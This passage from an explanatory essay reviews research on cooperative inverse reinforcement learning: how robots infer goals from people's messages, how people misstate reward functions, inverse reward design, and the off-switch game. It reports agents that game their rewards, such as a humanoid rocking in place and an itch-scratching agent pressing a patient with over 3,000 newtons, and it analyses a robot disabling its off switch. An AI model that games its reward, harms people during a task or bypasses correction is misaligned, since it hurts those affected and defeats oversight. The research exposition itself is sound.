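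The participants could also look up every value in a pop-up window, so they didn't have to put their own preferences into numbers. Their listeners were tourists in a story, not machines, and as guides the participants had no work of their own to stop doing. The experiment therefore supports the claim about what people say when a listener will act alone, but it doesn't test whether they would state everything and leave.

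### Teaching someone who sees different things

Testing the claim about misunderstanding requires a teacher and a learner who perceive the same situation differently. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) created such pairs with a game in which the learner has eight seconds to steer a robot and collect objects. Each round has twenty objects in four clusters, and the learner has time to reach only one. Circles earn points, triangles are worth nothing and squares lose points. Colour determines how many points, so a pink circle may be worth 8 to 10 and a circle of another colour only 1 or 2.

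The learner sees shapes and colours but not values. After each of the first nine rounds, a teacher who has watched the round either sends chat messages or replays it while the learner looks on. Some teachers see the values together with the learner's shapes and colours. Others see only the values, so they don't know what the learner is looking at.

The researchers recruited 547 people and analysed 164 pairs and 111 people who played alone. The highest possible score was 186.

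| Players | What the teacher saw | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs using chat | Values, shapes and colours | 100 |
| Pairs using chat | Values only | 59 |
| Pairs using demonstration | Values, shapes and colours | 98 |
| Pairs using demonstration | Values only | 105 |
| Alone, seeing shapes and colours | – | 59 |
| Alone, seeing values | – | 168 |

Hiding the shapes and colours lowered the chatting pairs' score by 41 points, or about 0.9 standard deviations, and they then did no better than people without a teacher. The demonstrating pairs scored 7 points higher with the features hidden, so the effect of hiding them differed by 48 points between the two kinds of teaching (p < 0.01).

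The teachers' messages explain the drop. Teachers who could see colours and shapes gave general rules about them, which the learner could use in every later round. Those who couldn't see them wrote about places and particular objects, as in "top left corner is the best", which is of little use once the objects have moved. Most demonstrators played as well as they could, which only requires seeing the values.

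But demonstration conveyed less detail. Sumers and colleagues used the learners' choices in the last three rounds to estimate how much each learner valued every shape, colour and combination of the two. Learners who had watched demonstrations better understood the general rule that circles are good. Only those whose teachers could chat and see the features gave enough weight to the most valuable combination of shape and colour. A learner who sees someone collect a pink circle can't tell whether its colour, its shape or both made it worth collecting.

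This extra precision didn't raise the average score in 2020, but it mattered more in a later pair of experiments. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) simplified the values to 1 and −1 and varied how complicated the rule was. The easiest rule depended on one feature, as in "blue is good", while the hardest combined colour, shape and fill. In a regression on data from 208 pairs, the odds that a learner correctly answered a question about an object were about 1.2 times as high after chat as after demonstration for the easiest rule, and about 3.6 times as high for the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. In a second experiment, with 284 pairs, hiding the features from some teachers again harmed chat but not demonstration.

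These results support Hadfield-Menell's ranking of the two methods, but not his claim that a misread message can make the robot do worse than if it had received none. The hidden features made the teachers' messages useless rather than harmful. The teachers in the 2020 game had practised with both displays and avoided colour words when they couldn't see the colours. The learners saw their score after every round, so they could notice bad advice, while the robot in a CIRL game never sees its reward.

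A closer test would swap pink and yellow on the learner's screen without telling the teacher or the learner. A teacher who wrote "pink is best" would then send the learner to the wrong objects. A demonstration should still work, because the learner would see which objects the teacher collected in the colours of his own screen.

### Reading actions as lessons

A robot that learns from demonstrations has to decide whether the person is only doing the task or also teaching it. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, proposed a solution to CIRL games in which she teaches and the robot expects her to. Their model of the human is

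P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

where b is the robot's belief. This looks like the choice rule from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, but Q now counts everything the pair can expect to earn, including what the robot will do better once her action has improved its belief.

The definition is circular, because the value of her action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's interpretation depends on how valuable the action would be to her under each θ. Fisac and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last step. At each step they look for a way for the human to act and a way for the robot to interpret her action that are consistent with each other. Their method allows for a human who makes mistakes, whereas the 2016 solution required perfect rationality and an agreement before the game.

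In their example, the human wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad, and she can't or won't tell it otherwise. Both dishes need tomatoes and bread, but only the salad needs spinach. On her second turn, she waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot doesn't work out that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it helps her make soup. She acts the same way in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because the robots interpret her actions differently.

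Fisac and colleagues also computed how often the pair cooks the right dish when there are four recipes and the robot starts with no idea which she wants:

| How reliably she chooses | Literal robot, human who ignores it | Pragmatic robot, human who teaches |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

If the human is very unreliable, both pairs do about as well as guessing among the four recipes. Otherwise the gain is large, and Malik and colleagues found a similar advantage in their own cooking game with various numbers of recipes. But these humans are simulated, and the ones in the right-hand column behave exactly as the pragmatic robot expects. The human and the robot also change together between columns, so the table doesn't show what happens when a pragmatic robot meets someone who isn't teaching.

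### People who were asked to teach

Milli and Dragan proved that this mismatch never does better than the reverse one. They illustrate the mismatch with a robot that must learn whether it may cross the grass. If walking on grass is forbidden, everyone takes the pavement. If it is allowed, a person who is only walking somewhere is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

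Suppose a robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that the grass is forbidden, then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot raises that probability to 2/3. A pragmatic robot becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, because it assumes the person is teaching, and a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was just walking somewhere, this certainty is unjustified.

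To test this on people, Milli and Dragan used data that the psychologist Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 participants. Each participant crossed a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The researchers told participants in the other group that a learner would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that participants would receive the learner's points as a bonus. This second group visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped over safe tiles to show that they were safe.

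Milli and Dragan then had each robot guess which of the eight reward functions a participant had been given. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference wasn't significant. The pragmatic robot had done better in simulations with humans who followed the teaching model exactly, so the problem was that real teachers didn't match the model.

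One reason is that some people who were asked to teach didn't. The literal model fit 89.7 per cent of the non-teaching group better than the teaching model did, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70 per cent taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell ten percentage points to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

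They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two ways of acting from one move to the next. An even mix best described the teaching group as a whole, and the pragmatic robot was right 97 per cent of the time when simulated people used that mix. When the researchers gave each simulated person the mix that fitted one real participant, the robot's accuracy again fell to 90 per cent, but it was still more accurate than the literal robot in these simulations. People must therefore have differed from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan couldn't identify.

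Giving the pragmatic robot the mixed model didn't help, even though that model predicted people's moves much better. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with a small example, restated here as a choice of routes. Of three people with goal A, two go left and one takes the middle route. Of six with goal B, two take the middle route and four go right. A first model gives the correct frequencies, and a second wrongly predicts that people with goal B take the middle route two times in three.

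The first model makes the nine choices four times as probable as the second does. But a robot that starts at even odds can't tell which goal someone on the middle route has using the first model. Using the second, it favours B by two to one, which matches the data. The better predictor is therefore worse for inferring goals. This result depends on the robot's starting odds, though. Twice as many people have goal B, and if the robot knew this, the first model, which is the correct one, would also give two to one.

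The mushroom experiment offers some evidence on the other side, because a pragmatic listener learned more from real people than a literal one did. Sumers and colleagues fed the 2,772 utterances to several simulated listeners and measured what each would earn on later patches. The literal listener earned 0.79 a patch. One that assumed every guide was thinking only of the present patch earned 0.83, and one that assumed a horizon of four earned 0.91. The best listener inferred the horizon from what the guide said and earned 0.94.

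All of this gain came from instructions, where the best listener earned 0.42 more than the literal one. If a guide says to take the spotted red mushroom, a pragmatic listener can infer that spots are probably good, whereas a literal one learns nothing about other mushrooms. On descriptions, the pragmatic listener earned 0.07 less than the literal one because it allowed for exaggeration when people had told the truth. A typed reward function is a description, so this result favours reading it literally, at least when the writer knows her rewards and the words have an agreed meaning.

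### The ceiling on a literal robot's belief

In July 2026 Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied that a literal robot also has a serious weakness. In their block-building game, shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The robot's initial belief that the human wants A is b.

A literal robot expects someone who wants A to place her block at the side. Either place is right for someone who wants B, so it expects her to choose the side half of the time. When the robot sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

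new belief in A = b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

This ceiling is below 1 whenever b is below 1. It is calculated assuming that she never makes a mistake, so greater reliability can't raise it. More generally, if k actions are best for her goal, and all k are among the m actions that are best for the alternative, the ceiling is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

The robot finishes A only if its belief in A is above ½. After she places her block at the side, that belief is 2b/(1 + b), which exceeds ½ only if b exceeds 1/3. Suppose b is 0.3 and she wants A. If she places her block at the side, the robot's belief in A rises only to 0.46, so it puts the last block on top and builds B. If she places her block on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants B and builds it. She therefore can't correct the robot in that step.

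A pragmatic robot gets past the ceiling by assuming that the human expects a literal robot that sometimes slips. With b at 0.1 and the amount of slipping that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use in most of their calculations, the literal robot would ruin shape B 22 per cent of the time after a block at the side and 12 per cent after a block on top. A human who wants B therefore earns 1.76 on average by starting on top and 1.56 by starting at the side. If she always takes the better option, she starts on top, so a block at the side can only mean that she wants A.

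This reasoning depends on her noticing a difference of 0.2. Under their formulas, a robot that models her with β = 5, as in one of Fisac and colleagues' cooking simulations, raises its belief in A from 0.1 to only 0.28 after seeing a block at the side, and it still builds B. It builds A only if it takes her β to be above about 10.4. A person with a β of 10.4 would choose the worse of two options one point apart about three times in 100,000.

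The paper's experiment consists of calculations of this kind and had no human participants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac computed both robots' beliefs for a range of priors and levels of reliability. As reliability rises, the literal robot's belief levels off at 2b/(1 + b), while the pragmatic robot's approaches 1 for any prior above zero.

They prove that the resulting pair of policies is optimal in what they call action-separable games, which meet two conditions. First, no two goals may share a best teaching action. Second, after any best teaching action, the pair must still be able to get as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The robot then learns the goal from one action, and the pair reaches the ceiling W. A program can check both conditions in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

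The paperclip game fails both conditions, because the human takes each of her three actions for many values of θ, and asking for a mixed batch can reduce the value of her own items. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games in which different goals lead to the same action to future work.

### What would settle the disagreement

The two sides agree on the inference. The grass and blocks examples pose the same problem, in which one action is right for both goals and one of the goals has no other right action. At even odds, the formula 2b/(1 + b) gives 2/3, the same probability the literal robot reaches in Milli and Dragan's illustration. Milli and Dragan see the pragmatic robot as jumping to a conclusion, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac see it as a robot that a person can steer.

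Which robot earns more in the block game depends on how many people teach. Let t be the share who do, and suppose that the rest act for the task alone. If b is below 1/3, the literal robot always builds B and earns 2(1 − b) on average. The pragmatic robot earns 2 with people who teach and 1 + b with the others. It therefore does better when

t > (1 − 3b) / (1 − b)

When b is 0.1, the pragmatic robot earns more only if over 78 per cent of people teach. When b is 0.2, half is enough, and when b is 0.3, about one in seven is. If 70 per cent taught, as in the grid data, the pragmatic robot would earn more whenever b was above 0.13. The 70 per cent figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from a different task and from people who had been told about a learner.

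Existing data can't establish the right share for a person working with a robot. Ho's participants never saw what the learner did with their demonstrations, and the mushroom guides got no feedback either. Someone who watches a robot respond may work out how it interprets her and adapt.

Researchers could randomly assign people to a literal or a pragmatic robot, without telling them which, and have them play the block game for many rounds with different priors and real money at stake. They would mainly measure how often people who want B start on top, and whether this changes with practice. Another group could type the name of the shape, to show how much reward the pairs lose when the robot has to infer it. At a prior of 0.1, Milli and Dragan's advice to use the literal robot would hold for this game if fewer than 78 per cent of people taught, even after practice. If people learned to start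 on top and the share rose above that, the pragmatic robot would be better.

Part of the disagreement would remain even then, because no experiment can determine how much weight one person's loss should have against smaller losses to others. At a prior of 0.1, one person in ten wants A, and with the literal robot she never gets it. Average reward can favour that robot only by counting her loss against the smaller losses that the pragmatic robot causes among the other nine.

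## When people cannot write down what they want

A robot can decode a message perfectly and still pursue the wrong goal if the human typed the wrong reward function. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.4 to her and a staple 0.6, but she has paperclips in mind and types only that she wants paperclips. The robot makes 90 paperclips, worth 36 to her, when 90 staples would have been worth 54. A better code wouldn't have prevented this misstatement, which differs from a misreading, where the robot decodes a correct message by the wrong rule.

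The human can't misstate her reward function in the basic CIRL game, because she observes θ at the start and chooses the best message for it. The model leaves out forgetting, carelessness and preferences she has never thought about, so any reason to expect misstatement has to come from what we know about people.

### Features that nobody thought of

People can consider only so many situations, and Hadfield-Menell gives another reason to expect them to misstate what they want, which is that a reward function may be missing features. Features are the properties of the world that a reward function can refer to, such as the number of staples. He told Filan that missing features cause many of the failures researchers worry about in theory, and some that he thinks have already happened. For example, Facebook's systems have features for how much people engage with the site, but none for how much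 they regret it. The company could look for a way to measure regret, but discovering such a side effect and building a measure of it into the system both take a long time.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares writing a reward function to writing employment and other contracts, and argues that misspecification is a fundamental problem, not merely the result of poor engineering. People partly make up for what a contract leaves out, because they count it against an action if their community considers it wrong. A robot that has only the typed function can't do this.

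If the robot's set of possible reward functions lacks the right feature, watching the human longer won't help. Filan remarked that Bayesian inference can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from leaving out the true hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give to each observation. Suppose the robot considers only two possibilities, that the human prefers paperclips or that she prefers staples, and expects her to make her favourite nine times in ten. Each batch of paperclips then multiplies the odds in favour of paperclips by 9. Even if the odds start at 999 to 1 against paperclips, four batches bring them to about 6.6 to 1 in favour.

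If the robot starts by giving a hypothesis zero probability, no evidence can raise it. Suppose she makes paperclips by day and staples at night, because the paperclip machine would wake her baby, and she works two day shifts for every night shift. The robot has no feature for noise, so it gives her real reason zero probability. After nine shifts it has seen six batches of paperclips and three of staples, so it puts the odds that she simply prefers paperclips at 9³, or 729 to 1, and runs the paperclip machine all night. After eighteen shifts the odds are over 500,000 to 1, so more data has made the robot more certain of a reward function she doesn't have.

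### What happens to whatever she leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when an incomplete reward function does more harm than good. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes that the human cares about, and her utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The human can't change the world herself. She gives the robot a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the L attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy until it can't increase it any further.

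Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. The designers tell it to maximise only revenue and engagement, which are the easiest to measure. As the system shifts resources towards them, the total rises until it reaches 20, with all four attributes at 5. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the other two are at zero, for a total of 14.14, which is less than at the start.

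Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the human left out of the reward function is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of them further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute she did include. This needn't be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy is disastrous. The condition is that for every utility level u, the set of states that are possible and have utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that if we keep changing the world in any one direction, it eventually becomes either impossible or worse than u. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes true utility down to u or below, for any u, however low, provided that an attribute she left out can fall far enough. If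 it doesn't hold, this guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy.

The loss can have no limit. Suppose a household robot affects the quality of the coffee, s₁, and the safety of the kitchen, s₂. Utility is s₁ + s₂, and the constraint is e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) ≤ 2. Utility is highest when both are 0, which gives a utility of 0. A robot that optimizes only coffee quality can never raise s₁ above about 0.693. It lowers safety to −5.07 to raise s₁ to 0.69, and to −8.13 to raise it to 0.693. If safety has no minimum, the robot keeps giving up more safety for smaller gains in coffee quality, and utility falls without limit.

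The disaster depends on worsening terms of trade like these. If utility and the constraint were both simply s₁ + s₂, the robot would exchange the two attributes one for one and utility wouldn't change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell capture the terms of trade in what they call an attribute's sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

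If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, as it does with diminishing returns, and two technical conditions hold, then the theorem applies.

In a second version of the model, the human sees the state at regular intervals and can send a new proxy or switch the robot off. She can avoid the loss this way if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only as far as needed to raise a mentioned one. If she always names the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, every small improvement in the proxy also improves her true utility. Regular check-ins don't help against a robot that may wreck the unmentioned attributes for a negligible gain in the mentioned ones, and her best worst-case policy is to switch that robot off at once.

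At the start of the recommendation example, the sensitivity of revenue and engagement is 0.5, and that of diversity and well-being is 0.07. Naming revenue and engagement is therefore the right first message, until all four attributes reach 5 and every sensitivity is 0.1. If revenue and engagement each rise by 1 a day, designers who check on the fourth day can stop the system at a total utility of 20. If they let it run past the sixth day, they are worse off than if they had never switched it on. The guarantee therefore requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with how often the designers check.

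The human and the robot also do well if the robot does not change any attribute she leaves out. If she then always names the most and the least sensitive attributes, the world converges to the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

All these results assume that the human knows her own utility and can tell which attributes matter most at the moment, and they limit only the length of her message. A person who doesn't know what she has left out may come back on the fourth day and see nothing wrong.

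### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

The theorems don't show how often people write the wrong reward function. For their 2023 paper *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to get an agent to solve a small task. The task takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible.

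Participants wrote a reward function by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They knew the goal, and a simple function that gives 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct. Even so, 53 per cent submitted a function whose best policy fails the task for some positions of the food and water. Of the 30 functions, 25 worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners.

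The main cause was that people rated how good each state was and forgot that the agent adds the ratings up. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best (1), being both was worst (−1), and being hungry but not thirsty (0.3) was better than being thirsty but not hungry (−0.35). The best policy for these ratings is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, which earns about 0.3 a step. Even if the agent never gets thirsty on the way to food nine steps away, a round trip earns roughly 2.7 on the way out, 10 during ten steps of eating and −9 on the thirsty walk back, an average of 0.13 a step.

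*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses this kind of mistake in general. In its main example, the agent earns a large reward for reaching the final goal, but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the written function gives even a small reward for an intermediate state, an agent that maximises its average reward stays there.

The drinking agent also shows that it can be hard to tell whether a person has misstated what they want or the algorithm has misinterpreted it. The participant's numbers are a reasonable ranking of the four states, and 83 per cent of participants weighed states in this way at some point. The numbers are a wrong reward function only because the algorithm adds them up.

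Participants had another reason to depart from the simple answer. They wanted an agent that would learn quickly, and a $10 bonus depended on its performance. Almost all (97 per cent) added rewards for intermediate steps, although every available algorithm could learn without such rewards. The 53 per cent figure still shows that people who know a goal exactly, and can express it in four numbers, often write down something else. But the robot in a CIRL game plans perfectly, so a human typing to it would not need to reward intermediate steps, and the figure is not an estimate of how often people would misstate their goals to such a robot.

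How an agent behaves under a given reward function also depends on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions for the same task by how well they worked, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). Twenty-two experts tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout. Fifteen of them had discarded another function that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

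People seem to choose better reward functions when they can compare a function's consequences with their own judgements. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose between reward functions for the same food and water task. When they saw a score for how well each function agreed with a person's ranking of possible outcomes, they chose functions that produced good agents 41 per cent more often than when they saw only the functions.

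In one of their examples, a safe car trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A trip with a 90 per cent chance of being safe and a 10 per cent chance of a crash is worth 4, so the function ranks it above staying parked. Someone who would rather stay parked disagrees with the function on one of the six possible comparisons, which gives a score of 0.67 out of 1. She can tell from this that the penalty for a crash is too small, and raising it above 90 resolves the disagreement. Stating her preference for staying parked may be easier for her than coming up with the number 90.

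### Letting a language model write the function

A person can now describe a task in a sentence and have a language model write the reward function as code. The model usually writes several candidates, trains an agent on each, and uses the results to revise the best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods of this kind on simulated robots. In one run, a model wrote eight reward functions from the same description of a button-pressing task. The agent trained on the best one succeeded 89 per cent of the time, while the agent trained on the worst never succeeded.

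Two of the researchers also watched recordings of the trained agents and rated whether each had completed the task and whether it had done so as a person would expect. Their ratings of success had a correlation with the benchmark's own scores of 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, 0.36 on tasks in which a robot assists a patient, and 0.26 on tasks for a humanoid robot. Nine of 67 humanoid agents earned more than three quarters of the available reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple controllers by hand, which earned similar rewards by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot.

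An agent that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. A human carer would be gentle even if the task description didn't mention force. The study had only two raters, both of them authors, so it can't establish how common such behaviour is, but nobody would want that agent. The language model saves the person from writing code, but her sentence can leave out the same things her reward function would have left out.

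The raters agreed much more on whether an agent had done its task (0.83) than on whether it had done it naturally (0.54). So even people who remember to ask for natural behaviour may mean different things by it.

### Reading the typed function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot should treat a typed reward function as evidence about the true one, and interpret it in light of the settings its author had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes the function with only dirt and grass in mind, but the robot later encounters lava. On land without lava, a function that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour, so the fact that she typed the second is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

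To make this precise, let φ(ξ) list the features of a route ξ, such as how many squares of grass it crosses, and let its reward be the weighted sum w·φ(ξ). Alice's true weights are w*, and she types proxy weights w̃ for a training world M̃. Let φ̃ be the average features of the routes that a robot using w̃ would take in that world. The model of Alice is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

This is the usual exponential choice rule, with typing a function as the action. She is more likely to type a function if the behaviour it leads to in the training world is good by her true weights. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief becomes

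P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

where Z̃(w) adds up exp(β w·φ̃) over all the functions she might have typed.

Suppose the training world has two routes, a short one over grass and a longer one over dirt. The dirt route is worth 1 more to someone who dislikes grass, and the grass route is worth 1 more to someone who doesn't care. Half of the reward functions Alice could type send the robot over grass and half send it over dirt, and she types one that sends it over dirt. With β = 2, the probability of typing such a function is 0.88 for someone who dislikes grass and 0.12 for someone who doesn't care, so a robot that started at even odds now assigns probability 0.88 to her disliking grass. Neither route has lava, so if the robot started with even odds that she minds lava, those odds stay the same, even if she typed a zero for it.

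In realistic cases Z̃(w) is very hard to compute, because the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every function Alice might have typed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of functions. The other sums over routes instead of functions, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave in the training world if it followed the typed function, then learns as if it had watched Alice demonstrate that behaviour β times.

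A typed reward function can specify a value for every situation, but under this second approximation the robot learns no more from it than from demonstrations in the situations Alice considered. A robot that believes she considered only dirt and grass ignores the −10 for lava even if she did think about lava and typed that value on purpose.

### Avoiding the lava

A robot that is uncertain about lava may still drive through it. If the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10 or 10, its mean is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward, as it does in a CIRL game, drives through whenever that is shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot averse to risk. It samples possible weights from its belief and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward. In preliminary tests, this worked better when the robot took the worst case separately at each step, and when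 it measured rewards relative to the average features of the training world.

The training grids were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test grids were 5 per cent lava. In the simplest test, the robot had a feature for lava, and the typed function gave that feature an arbitrary weight. In another, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but in the test one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. In both tests, a robot that treated the function as evidence entered lava less often than one that took it literally. In the two-sensor test, it went to the target that both sensors identified.

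The harder tests had no feature for lava. The robot received each square as a list of 50 numbers, and Alice's intended rewards were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When she fitted a reward function directly to the 50 numbers, using examples of the three terrains she knew, the robot again mostly avoided lava. When she first built a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, both robots did worse, because the classifier could label lava as target before the robot reasoned about rewards.

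These results show that the method can protect against something the designer never thought of. But Alice was a simulation, so no person wrote any of the reward functions. A robot that avoids whatever is unfamiliar also avoids good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give as an example.

### The same idea for ordinary language

People rarely type in the weights of a reward function. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, applied the method to the game in which a guide advises a mushroom picker. A sentence such as "blue is −2" replaces the proxy reward function, and the listener infers from it the values the guide had in mind.

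Inverse reward design assumes that the robot knows which world the author was designing for, but a listener often doesn't know which situations a speaker has in mind. A guide who says "take the spotted red one" may be talking only about the mushrooms in the patch in front of them, or she may mean that spotted red ones are the best to look for anywhere. Sumers and colleagues simulated a guide who was thinking only of the first patch. A listener who assumed that she had many patches in mind drew conclusions that were too general, and did worse on later patches than one who took her words literally.

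Their remedy is the kind of listener who did best with real people's advice, one who infers the horizon as well as the values. He starts with equal probabilities for six horizons, from one patch to ten:

P(w | s, u) ∝ Σ_H P(u | w, s, H) P(H) P(w)

Here u is what she said, s is the patch she could see, and H is the horizon. This listener learned less from each sentence than one who knew the horizon, but avoided the harm of guessing it wrong.

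### What the robot still has to get right

If the human in the keyboard case types her reward function to a robot that reads it as evidence, the robot may remain uncertain about everything she didn't consider, which gives it a reason to ask her. Suppose it comes to unfamiliar ground that is equally likely to be harmless or to be lava. Crossing gains 2 if the ground is harmless and loses 10 if it is lava, so crossing without asking is worth −4 on average, and going round is worth 0. If asking her subtracts 0.5 from the reward, asking is worth 0.5 on average, because half the time the robot learns that it can cross safely and gain 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be an important use of the method. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) develops a related idea, in which the designer revises her function over several rounds as the system proposes new environments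 to test it in. Fourteen robotics experts tried this kind of revision on simplified driving tasks.

But the human in Filan's version of the game has left. A robot that can't ask has to choose between going round every unfamiliar patch and gambling. So she again has a reason to stay within reach after typing. (The same uncertainty bears on whether the robot will let her switch it off.)

The method also depends on a correct model of how people misstate their goals. It assumes that they type functions that work in the settings they have in mind, with random and independent errors. The experiment with the thirsty agent partly fits this assumption. Of the 16 faulty functions, 11 worked when food and water were in adjacent corners. If the people who wrote them had only that layout in mind, a robot that knew this would trust the functions there and become cautious when food and water were further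 apart. The other five failed even with adjacent corners. A robot using this method would take each of them as evidence that the writer wanted the behavior it produced, and a larger β would make the robot more confident in the wrong goal. Since most participants made the same kind of mistake, asking more people wouldn't necessarily average it out.

Even a perfect model of these errors doesn't help if the robot's candidate reward functions don't include the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. Its candidates are weighted sums of the three, and probably none of them comes close to what Alice wants. A robot with no measure of regret or of the force on a patient's arm likewise can't be uncertain about how much they matter. It might notice that a situation looks unfamiliar, as with the unlabelled lava, but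 only if the difference affects something it can observe.

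## Whether a robot that thinks it knows the goal still accepts correction

The CIRL paper opens with a 1960 warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. If people cannot effectively interfere with the operation of a machine they use, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In the paper's last paragraph, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues return to the warning and advise designers "not to put a specific purpose into the machine at all", but to build machines that converge on the right purpose as they go along. In the keyboard equilibrium, the human puts in a specific purpose with her first message.

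What she types does go into the robot's belief and not its objective, which is still to maximise her reward, whatever that turns out to be. A belief can change. But this helps only if something she does later can still change it, and the argument for worry is that nothing will:

1. A human with a rich channel states her goal once.
2. The robot's belief then concentrates on what it read.
3. Her later actions tell it nothing new about θ, so it gains nothing by asking her or waiting for her.
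4. People sometimes misstate their goals, and robots sometimes misread them.
5. An error therefore goes uncorrected while the robot acts on it.

The first two steps describe one optimal policy pair, though other equilibria exist. Most of the dispute is about the third step, and the studies of misreading and misstatement support the fourth.

### What a robot gains by waiting

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied when a robot benefits from letting a person stop it. The robot is considering an action worth U to that person, no matter which of them decides on it. Switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once stands for every way of bypassing the person, including disabling the switch.

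Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 10 = −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human, who knows U, allows the action if U is 10 and stops it if U is −100, so waiting is worth 9 on average.

If she always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two moves. Its advantage over the better of them is

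min( E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0) )

which is above zero whenever the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative. The advantage shrinks quickly as the robot becomes surer. If its belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 10, waiting gains 0.83 when the standard deviation is 10, 0.04 when it is 5, and about a ten-millionth when it is 2. A robot certain that U is 10 gets 10 whether it waits or not.

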